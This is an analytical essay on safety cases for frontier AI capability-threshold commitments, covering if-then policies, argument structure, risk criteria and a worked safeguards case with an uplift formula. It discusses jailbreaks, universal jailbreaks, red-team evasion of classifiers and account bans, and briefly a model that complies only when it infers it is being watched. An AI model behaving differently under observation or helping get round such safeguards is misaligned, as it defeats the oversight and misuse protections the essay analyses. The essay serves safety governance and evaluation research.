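# Safety cases as the justification for capability-threshold safety commitments

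## What capability-threshold commitments promise and what a safety case is

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies that tie safety measures to dangerous capabilities. A company might promise, for instance, that if a model can teach a novice to make a biological weapon, certain protections will be in place or the company will stop work on the model. Such a promise is an *if-then commitment*, and the level of capability at which it takes effect is a *capability threshold*. The protections are *safeguards*, which include anything that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate models that screen its inputs and outputs), monitoring, account bans, limits on access, and security for the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

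A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since taken it up. Since 2024, researchers and some AI developers have tried to combine safety cases with capability-threshold commitments. When a model passes a threshold, the developer would write a safety case to show that its safeguards are good enough.

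### One commitment, worked through

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, did much to popularize the term "if-then commitment". His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Today only a small share of people have the expertise to make a dangerous biological agent, and few of them want to. A model that could act as an expert adviser would remove the need for that expertise for anyone with access to it.

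The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a model that can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with.

The "then" part sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The first condition depends on the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store such a model, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

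The ideal test of whether a model has reached the threshold would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group make a weapon. The difference is the model's *uplift*, which is how much it raises a person's chance of causing the harm compared with the tools available without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Novices can attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can play the part of a future model over chat, and testers can turn the transcripts into questions for automated tests. The least expensive substitute is to ask the model biology questions directly. These questions are easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has reached the threshold. Companies can therefore leave a buffer and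 act when a model comes near the threshold.

Methods for testing the "then", whether the safeguards are good enough, are less developed. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests red teaming, in which skilled testers try to extract the dangerous advice and certify the safeguards only if their attempts fail. For the security of the weights, he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the protection needed against different kinds of thief. He also lists how to tell whether safeguards are good enough as one of the approach's "huge open questions".

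### From a proposal to twelve policies

Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things such a policy should contain: the limits beyond which further scaling would be unsafe, the protections needed up to those limits, the evaluations that would give early warning, the response if capabilities advanced faster than protections (including a pause), and a way to hold the company to its commitments. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and proposed them as a first step before regulation. Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, September 2023.

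Governments took up the idea the following May. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in France. In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, they commit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They also agree to proceed with a model only if they assess that *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments therefore presuppose a judgement that the safeguards are adequate, but they don't specify what form that judgement should take or who, if anyone, outside the company should check it.

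By December 2025, twelve companies had policies of this kind: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared these policies and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies, of twelve |
| --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
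| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Every company describes safeguards for deployed models. By METR's count, three of them (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) have no capability threshold, so they don't clearly state which capabilities would trigger those safeguards. The counts record only whether an element is present, not whether any company's safeguards would be enough for a model past its threshold.

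### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains the parts of a safety case with an example about cyberattacks. The writer starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly, such as that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The writer then divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until they are specific enough to check against evidence. One of the most specific claims might be that the model scored no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks.

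Each step down the tree needs its own justification. Splitting cyber risk into several kinds of attack works only if the list of attacks is complete, and substituting a test for the real activity works only if the test resembles that activity. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the tree as side-claims, which need evidence like any other claim. Stating and supporting these assumptions is the main difference between a safety case and a collection of test results.

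The case also needs a *context*, which specifies who can use the model, through what service and for how long. It also needs an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk or the test that the argument must meet. Proposals differ a good deal on this criterion. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the deployment period. Goemans and colleagues decline to use a number, arguing that nobody can yet evaluate such numbers reliably for frontier AI and that a figure would suggest more rigour than exists.

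A small tree for biological misuse might look like this. The company and its model are invented.

- **Top claim:** offering the model through the company's own chat service for the next six months keeps the added risk of a mass-casualty biological attack below the accepted level.
  - **Claim 1:** novices who use the service cannot get enough help to make a weapon. The evidence is a red-team exercise against the refusals and classifiers, plus drills that measure how much help a tester gathers before staff ban the account.
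  - **Claim 2:** outsiders cannot steal the weights. The evidence is a security audit and a simulated break-in.
  - **Side-claim:** claims 1 and 2 cover every route by which the model could contribute to an attack. The evidence is a review of possible routes by outside biosecurity experts.

The six months and the chat service are the context. The accepted level of risk is the acceptance criterion, and someone has to state it before the argument can succeed or fail.

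A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument. If a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's restrictions) that works on every biology question is circulating online, Claim 1 is false. This is called a rebutting defeater. If the red team had two days and no biologists, Claim 1 could still be true, but the exercise is poor evidence for it. This is called an undercutting defeater. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers of a safety case to actively look for defeaters and record them, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

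Doubts about the parts of a safety case also accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a cyber case with seven components, all of which must hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Conversely, 95% confidence in each component gives only about 70% confidence in the whole. A real case has far more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues note that several diverse arguments for the same claim could improve these figures, but they doubt that anyone can honestly claim 99.3% confidence in judgements about future events.

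### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate each with the example of a robber and a diamond. In an *inability argument*, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. In a *control argument*, the developer argues that the model could cause the harm if left unrestricted, but that the measures around it prevent this, as a jail cell stops a capable thief. In a *trustworthiness argument*, the developer argues that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not, like a robber firmly committed to obeying the law. In a *deference argument*, the developer relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers, as the diamond's owner might rely on a security manager.

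Inability arguments are the simplest, and developers relied on them for their early models. A capability threshold marks roughly the point where these arguments stop working. Once a model can give a novice serious help with a weapon, the developer has to make a *safeguards argument* that its safeguards keep the risk below the accepted level. For misuse, this usually combines two of the four kinds of argument. Classifiers and account bans fall under control, while a claim that the model itself resists jailbreaks falls under trustworthiness. In both cases the developer has to make an *affirmative case*, a positive argument that the risk is acceptable. The developer can no longer rely on a report that testers found nothing alarming, because a model past the threshold has already shown an alarming capability.

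### What a list of safeguards leaves open

Suppose a company's model has passed the biological threshold, and the company has promised to use classifiers, monitoring and account bans. Its classifier misses four harmful requests in ten, its staff review flagged conversations once a week, and banned users open new accounts in a minute. The company has kept its promise, but the model may still give a patient novice most of what he needs.

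Karnofsky's version of the commitment avoids this defect because its conditions describe results (a determined person reliably fails) rather than particular measures. Checking that a classifier is switched on can't confirm such a result, so someone has to argue for it from evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes a safety case, which is an argument about outcomes, from a checklist of good practices.

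The published policies contain little of this argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company gives reasons to believe that its pairs of thresholds and safeguards keep residual risk below the level it tolerates. On that criterion, nine of the twelve policies scored 10% or less, and the best scored 50%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped propose the framework that the criteria follow. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be less than what they do, but outsiders have only the written policies to judge by.

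A company that only lists its safeguards hasn't shown whether they are strong enough, whether they cover every route to harm, or how long they will remain adequate.

Judging whether safeguards are strong enough requires a standard and a measurement. Stelling and colleagues found that no company states its risk tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood, and that none sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. The second finding seems slightly too strong, because the excerpts that METR collected include a measurable threshold from xAI, which accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. But xAI's threshold lacks an argument for why one in 20 on this benchmark corresponds to a tolerable chance of an attack, when an attacker may ask the same thing 20 different ways.

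Even perfect classifiers on a chat service do not prevent misuse through stolen weights or by a customer who has permission to retrain the model. Coverage of all routes to misuse is therefore a separate claim, and testing alone cannot establish it because testers try only the routes they have thought of. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some. A developer can at best argue that its red team is about as good at finding routes as the likely attackers, and that the safety margin is wide enough to allow for routes both have missed. Goemans and colleagues face the same problem with forms of cyberattack that do not yet exist, and rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the case.

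The answer also goes out of date, sometimes without any change to the model. Users find new jailbreaks, and better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, can make the same weights more capable than they were in testing. Yet in Stelling and colleagues' study, nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in outside risk, such as more capable attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. Clymer and colleagues handle this by tying each case to a deployment window, after which the developer must have the case reassessed, and by having auditors revoke approval earlier if new evidence invalidates the argument.

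## Proposals to attach a safety case to each threshold

The first threshold policies left the argument for their safeguards largely implicit. From 2023, several researchers proposed requiring developers to write out this argument before building or releasing a dangerous model. Their proposals differ mainly on what should trigger the requirement and who decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Pistillo's finer triggers

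Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has made the most direct attempt to write safety cases into the policies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects other researchers' complaints about the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One complaint is that the policies were vague. OpenAI's 2023 policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently. Anthropic hadn't yet defined its highest thresholds. Critics also wanted the policies to describe the path from a capability to a catastrophe, the setting in which people would use the model, and the probability of harm. Outsiders also struggle to check compliance, partly because each company defines its thresholds differently.

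To fix the "if" half of the commitment, Pistillo proposes replacing broad capability thresholds with *precursory capabilities*, smaller skills that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. For example, a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen must first be able to work out why a laboratory step failed. A company that tests for these skills can rule out the dangerous capability when one is missing, and gets early warning when one appears. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on one list of these skills, so that every company tests for the same things. An international standard usually takes about three years, so he suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree on a first version sooner. He accepts that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, and would start with the ones they agree on.

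For the "then" half, Pistillo points out that the policies already depend on a kind of safety case. A company that releases a model because it falls below every threshold is making an inability argument without writing it down. Pistillo would have the company write that argument for each new system, at least before further development, before internal use and before release. If the company had too little confidence in the case, it would strengthen its safeguards and amend the policy that had called for weaker ones. Hypothetically, Anthropic might find, while writing a case for a more capable model, that its security standard for models that can do AI research on their own no longer contains the risk.

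The strictest commitment Pistillo suggests is that a company won't scale up or deploy any further until a safety case shows that the system is safe. A company that found one of the listed skills in its model would have to pause unless it could make a solid inability or control argument. An inability argument is still possible at that stage because the model may lack the other skills it would need. Pistillo's proposal therefore requires a company to make a written case before it has to rely on its safeguards.

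His sample policy wording is weaker than this description. Under it, the company would "take the following measures to contain the risk", but he leaves the measures blank. He also gives no figure for the accepted risk or for the confidence a case must reach.

### One framework, many cases

Buhl and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024, explain how the two documents fit together. A company's safety framework covers everything it builds, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's research body for AI risks, divides the work in the same way. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, explain on the Institute's behalf that the framework sets out general conditions for safe development and deployment, and that the developer uses a case to test a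 particular system against them. (Marie Buhl is an author of both accounts.)

According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer making a safety case must justify its framework as well as show that it did everything the framework lists. If the biological threshold is set at the level of help a trained virologist could give, the developer of a model just below that level has to explain why help from a slightly worse adviser doesn't already make an attack much more likely. If the developer only reports that the model fell short of the threshold, it assumes that the threshold is in the right place.

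Buhl and colleagues also see flexibility as an advantage of safety cases. Nobody can specify today exactly which safeguards a much more capable model will need. A company can instead promise that its safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and argue that they are once the model exists. However, outsiders can often check whether a company runs a classifier it promised to run, while the value of a promise of sufficient safeguards depends on the argument behind it and the people who judge that argument. If a company replaces the specific promise with the general one and then writes a poor case, outsiders have less assurance than they had before.

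### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator name the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each. Developers would have to show that their activities stay below those levels. These "thresholds" are levels of risk, so they are acceptance criteria rather than capability thresholds. Examples include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that lead to a major global security risk, the same figure for widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

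Wasil and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations, and they are incomplete as criteria because they have no time period attached. The nuclear standard they cite as a model requires the expected frequency of reactor core damage to be below once in 10,000 years. With the AI figures, a developer couldn't tell whether 1 in 100,000 applies to a year, to a single model or to everything the company ever does.

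Wasil and colleagues argued in 2024 that a regulator could ask for more than test scores, including evidence about a model's internal workings and training, and about the company's information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. They want evidence about internal workings because two models can behave identically in testing for different reasons. For example, one may have learned to follow instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that the evaluator is paying attention. Developers could train pairs like this on purpose and then show that their tools for reading a model's internals can tell the two apart on inputs where both give the same output. Wasil and colleagues conceded that research on such tools had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

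They contrast their approach with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. That framework is voluntary and sets no risk tolerance, so a company could follow it conscientiously without stating how much risk is too much.

An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would prohibit development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety. Because computing power is the trigger, the developer has to make its argument before anyone has found a dangerous capability. Miotti and Wasil also admit that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

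### The sequence

Taken together, the proposals describe a process. Suppose that the invented company from the earlier biological example follows it with two successive models.

1. The company sets the capability threshold, which is the ability to coach a novice through making a dangerous agent. It sets the acceptance criterion at the same time, as a limit on the added chance of a mass-casualty attack. If it waited until the results were in, it could choose a limit to fit them.
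2. It evaluates the first model during training and starts drafting the case. Buhl and colleagues recommend an early draft because it shows which safeguards the company should build into the model, for instance by filtering the training data. Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues likewise object to treating a case as a justification written once development is over.
3. The first model scores well below the threshold, so the company writes an inability argument. It has to show that the threshold is in the right place, that its tests drew out the model's full ability, and that it has left a margin for later improvements. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the margin includes a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must prepare a new case.
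4. The second model passes the threshold. The inability argument is no longer available, and the company writes a safeguards argument about what users can extract from the service and whether thieves can take the weights.
5. Reviewers examine the case. In the Institute's description, a red team either returns it to the writer with objections or passes it on. Reviewers can also rerun some of the evaluations, or ask an outside group for a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.
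6. A decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, approves the case or rejects it. After a rejection the company can improve the safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or hold it back.
7. After release, the company tracks the figures on which the case depends. If the argument assumes that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, staff measure the rate in real use. A new jailbreak is a reason to reopen the case. Staff who respond to it can look up whether the writers had allowed for such an attack, and then decide whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

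### How the burden of proof shifts

The developer formally bears the burden of proof throughout this process. Buhl and colleagues presume that any system, even a weak model, is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. In practice, the burden is light below the threshold, where a company can release a model if its tests find nothing alarming. When AISI announced its research on safety cases in 2024, it judged that arguments from capability evaluations were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary capabilities.

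Inconclusive evidence about safeguards leads to a different decision once a model passes the threshold. Suppose the company's red team spent two weeks looking for a way round the classifiers and found none, but nobody knows whether two weeks was long enough. This doubt hardly matters if the model can't help with a weapon, and the release goes ahead, but if it can, the release should wait because the company hasn't yet shown that its safeguards work.

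Evidence that safeguards work is also harder to get than evidence of inability. An inability argument can rest on a model's poor score on an easy test. The nearest equivalent for safeguards is a test by a red team stronger than the likely attackers. If skilled testers with inside knowledge fail, a novice should fail too. But a company can hire only a limited number of testers for a limited time, whereas a public service may face thousands of attackers for as long as it runs, and any one of them can publish a method that the others copy. The company therefore also needs evidence that it would notice a successful attack and respond in time.

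This burden gives companies a reason to release models in stages, because a convincing safety case for release to 100 vetted laboratories is much easier to write than one for release to the general public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents staged release as a benefit of the approach.

### When the criterion or the reviewer is missing

The proposals assume that a company that has to argue for its safeguards will end up with better ones, or will hold back models it can't defend. This holds only if the argument can fail, which requires a stated standard and someone with the power to reject the argument.

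The same evidence and reasoning can lead to release under one risk limit and refusal under another. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 20,000 chance of a catastrophic attack through its model over a one-year deployment. That is one-twentieth of the limit Clymer and colleagues give as an example, 0.1% over the deployment period, so the company could release the model. But it is five times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues use as an illustration, if that figure is read as yearly, and 500 times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Under either of those limits, the company could not release the model. The comparison is rough because the examples define the harm differently.

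A criterion doesn't have to be a probability. Developers of self-driving cars often argue that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and Buhl and colleagues accept that early AI cases may use broad qualitative goals or stand-ins such as capability thresholds. But a reviewer must be able to conclude that the system fails the criterion. "The model poses no unacceptable risk" doesn't meet that requirement if nobody has said what is unacceptable. Reviewers can still find gaps in such a case, for example that it ignores the theft of model weights or relies on a test that doesn't resemble the real task. They cannot say that the remaining risk is too high, because the company can describe any level of risk as acceptable. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to specify the top-level claim among the unsolved research problems, which means that the Institute's own method still lacks a settled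 standard.

The other condition is a reviewer who can reject the safety case. Buhl and colleagues report that, in other industries, errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases when there is no capable review body. They advise companies to have different parts of the organisation write, review and stress-test a case. They also acknowledge that an ethics board would be a more independent reviewer than the company's own safety team but would have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. Even a good internal reviewer reports to executives who want to release the product, and nothing in the internal version of the scheme prevents them from overruling an objection. In nuclear power and on offshore oil and gas installations, by contrast, an operator needs a regulator to approve its safety case before it gets a licence.

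Buhl and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which developers would send their safety cases to a regulator that has no power to reject them, penalise developers or restrict deployment. The regulator would learn how the leading companies manage risk, and could use that knowledge to write rules for less advanced systems or to prepare for stronger powers later. This would be useful, but the benefit comes from sharing information, and a well-organised file of test results could supply much of it.

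If both conditions are missing, a plain list of required safeguards may serve the public better than a safety case. Anyone with access can see whether a company has broken a rule such as "ban accounts within an hour of a confirmed violation". Buhl and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators combine safety cases with specific rules where they understand the risk well enough to write them.

### Can early cases be rough?

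Proponents acknowledge that these conditions are mostly unmet but argue that companies should start anyway. Buhl and colleagues say that the first cases can simply spell out the arguments already implicit in published frameworks and in the reports that accompany new models. They expect methods to improve as people write and review real cases, and they warn decision-makers not to rely on the results until the methods are more robust. The Institute takes a similar view and publishes sketches and templates, but it concedes that nobody can yet write a full and correct case for a frontier system. Pistillo regards current cases as best guesses that make a company's reasoning visible.

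Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will get much further than that. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he argues that a case which others can audit, with thorough arguments and no important errors, is substantially harder to produce than sufficient evidence of safety. A company's evidence might convince an expert who spent a long time studying all of it, but the company might still be unable to write a document that would convince an auditor. Buhl and colleagues consider this possibility in a footnote and find it hard to imagine in practice. If Greenblatt is right, a strict requirement would block some safe models, and companies would be under pressure to ignore it. According to Pistillo, Greenblatt thinks companies have a less than 20% chance of succeeding at high-assurance cases and are unlikely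 to pause if they fail.

In reply, Pistillo suggests that companies could wait to add safety cases to their policies until developers have published the first ones, and could phase in the commitment to act on the results. That would make the scheme easier to adopt, but until that commitment is in force, a company could write a safety case, find it unconvincing and release the model anyway.

Rough safety cases are easiest to defend for models below the threshold. A mistake in an inability argument does limited damage if the model is far from dangerous, and the company gains practice in stating assumptions and answering reviewers. Much of that practice carries over to later models, but it provides no evidence that a classifier will stop a determined attacker. Buhl and colleagues note that control and trustworthiness arguments lack well-established methods and real-world testing, and that the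 stakes will be higher by the time developers depend on them. For a sufficiently dangerous model, they reject rough cases and say the developer should keep the model off the market until it can produce an adequate one.

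## A worked argument that misuse safeguards are adequate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a complete safeguards argument for a hypothetical developer. Companies already run large red-teaming exercises, but the results are hard to turn into a decision. If testers need nine hours to get harmful answers out of a model, it isn't obvious whether the company should release it. In an accompanying post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI asks how to measure the strength of safeguards and what score a given level of risk requires. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that some developers had begun to explore the same problem.

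### The claim and the attacker

The invented developer sells access to an AI assistant. In testing, the developer found that the assistant without safeguards would meaningfully help someone pursue a route to large-scale harm, so it can't make an inability argument. Its top claim, the acceptance criterion, is that the assistant with its safeguards adds less than a stated amount of expected harm, T. Clymer and colleagues don't fix T's value or unit, which could be deaths per year or financial damage, and suggest deriving it from the risk levels in the company's own framework. The developer has to show that its safeguards make a dangerous model about as risky as a less capable model without safeguards.

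The attacker is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A project counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These figures, like the others in the paper, are illustrative. Trained experts fall outside this description, so the developer needs a separate claim that the assistant can't push risk above T in any other way. The evidence for that claim is experts' reading of the capability tests.

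The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on inputs and outputs. It checks customers' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours it retrains its models on the jailbreaks it has found.

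### Measuring the effort

To test these safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. The developer hides the set from the team that builds the safeguards, so the team can't tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfill the requests, using any wording they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

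These curves are useful only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The developer therefore hires people with a record of getting round safeguards, pays them for success, and gives them any resource a novice could obtain. It excludes anyone who owns shares in the company, since shareholders gain if the safeguards look strong. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker has to follow the order of the project. This makes the test conservative, meaning it should underestimate the effort a real attacker would need.

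The company tests account bans separately, because testers who were actually banned would spend time opening new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks. When a tester would have been banned, the company tells him and adds the time needed to get a new account to his total. A second red team estimates this time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for methods that testers can't legally try.

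The daily retraining creates a different problem, because a tester who found a *universal jailbreak* (a method that works on practically any request) could work through the whole set before the next retraining. The experts judge that a real novice can use only about three answers a day, so during the test the developer retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

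### From effort to risk

The next step is an *uplift model*, a formula that converts the testers' hours into expected harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who has worked for time *t* succeeds. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates R for a world without its assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below T.

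The formula represents the safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice can use three answers a day. After 20 days with an unprotected assistant, he has 60 answers and some chance of success. If the red team's results imply that getting 60 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, he reaches the same chance only on day 60, and many attackers would have given up by then. Clymer and colleagues write this as p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q), where *r* is the number of answers, *Q* is the number of requests per day, and *E(r)* is the total time needed to get *r* answers past the safeguards. The curves p₁ and p₂ give the chance of success with the unprotected and the protected assistant.

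The formula also shows why universal jailbreaks matter so much. E(r) keeps growing throughout the project if each request needs its own jailbreak, but it barely grows once the attacker has a universal one, because each further answer then takes almost no effort.

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Another is that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The assumption that the number of attempts per year, *a*, is fixed seems to me the most doubtful. Both calculations use the same *a*, so if news of a capable assistant leads more people to try, the formula omits the extra attempts unless the developer deliberately overestimates *a*.

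### Reopening the case after release

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. After release, the red team keeps working, for months if necessary, and monitors social media and black markets for new methods. If its results indicate that risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

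Whether a one-month response is fast enough depends on how quickly someone could cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues simulate a worst case in which a universal jailbreak appears and every safeguard stops working at once. Risk climbs quickly, then levels off higher than before. With the example's settings, risk passes T three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response leaves a margin. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes only a few days, and the paper leaves that kind of harm as an open question.

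The month begins only when the developer notices the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had already circulated for ten weeks in places the developer doesn't watch, risk would pass T before the month ended. The promise to respond is also weakly supported, since the evidence for it is the developer's own policy. In their template for cyber risk, Goemans and colleagues list a defeater that applies here too: developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market.

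The case also has a gap on theft of the weights. The example's only evidence on this point is that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A real developer would need a full argument about security.

### An invented sum

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, can show how the same safeguards may pass or fail. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack. Without the model, 0.1% of them succeed, which is 0.1 successes a year. With the unprotected model, 1% would succeed, or one a year, so the model adds 0.9 successes a year. This exceeds the company's limit of 0.1 extra successes a year, so the company can't release the model without safeguards.

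Now suppose that the safeguards either stop a person completely or don't hinder them at all. If 5% of attempters get past them, the model adds 5% of 0.9, or 0.045 successes a year, and the company may release it. If 50% get past, the model adds 0.45 and the company may not. The limit is about 11%. The same list of safeguards is consistent with either result, so only a test of the safeguards can show whether the share who get past is below the limit.

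The 5% result may be less safe than it looks. Risk would have to more than double to reach the limit, but the inputs are multiplied together, so their errors compound.

| Inputs | Extra successes per year | Limit of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimates, 5% get past | 0.045 | Passes |
| 300 attempts instead of 100 | 0.135 | Fails |
| 3% succeed with the unprotected model, instead of 1% | 0.145 | Fails |
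| Attempts, added chance of success and share getting past all 31% higher | 0.101 | Fails |
| Nobody succeeds without the model | 0.050 | Passes |

No single estimate in the fourth row is badly wrong. An error of 31% would be small for a guess about how many people will attempt a mass-casualty attack. The success rate without the model matters much less because it is low.

The calculation also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are typical of everyone who tries, but they are probably more skilled and more patient. If the five who get through would succeed 4% of the time with the model and 0.4% without it, the model adds 0.18 expected successes and the argument fails, even though only 5% got past. The full uplift model handles patience better because it follows attackers over time, but it has no separate term for skill.

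### What anyone can measure

The effort needed to get past the safeguards is the easiest input to measure. A company can hire testers and record their hours, although it still has to judge how those hours compare with the time a novice would need.

Researchers can partly measure how much an unprotected model helps attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, notes that automated tests are easy to repeat but capture little of the back-and-forth involved. Trials that compare people with and without a model come closer to real misuse, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that they should become standard practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the largest, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans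 and 67 experts graded them. The researchers recommend fixing the criteria before collecting data, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results, and expect them to need recalibration as models improve.

Even a clear result from such a trial is hard to put into the formula. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about one in three of the AI group would have. But a feasible protocol is only one step towards an attack, and the volunteers didn't have an attacker's motives or face the same practical obstacles. Someone still has to judge how a better protocol changes the chance of completing the whole attack.

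The remaining inputs are mostly judgement. No experiment can establish how many people will attempt an attack next year, how long they will persist, or how much damage a success would do. In the example, the only evidence that the uplift model's assumptions and parameters are conservative is "expert assessment". The limit T is a decision about how much risk to accept, so testing cannot settle it.

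More testing therefore improves only some parts of the estimate. A company that doubled its red team would learn more about the 5% but not about the 100 attempts. Doubts about the separate steps also add up across the argument, as Barrett and colleagues showed with figures for a seven-part case.

### How an inability argument differs

An inability argument needs fewer of these numbers. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template moves from the overall claim to evidence in three stages. The developer first chooses *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

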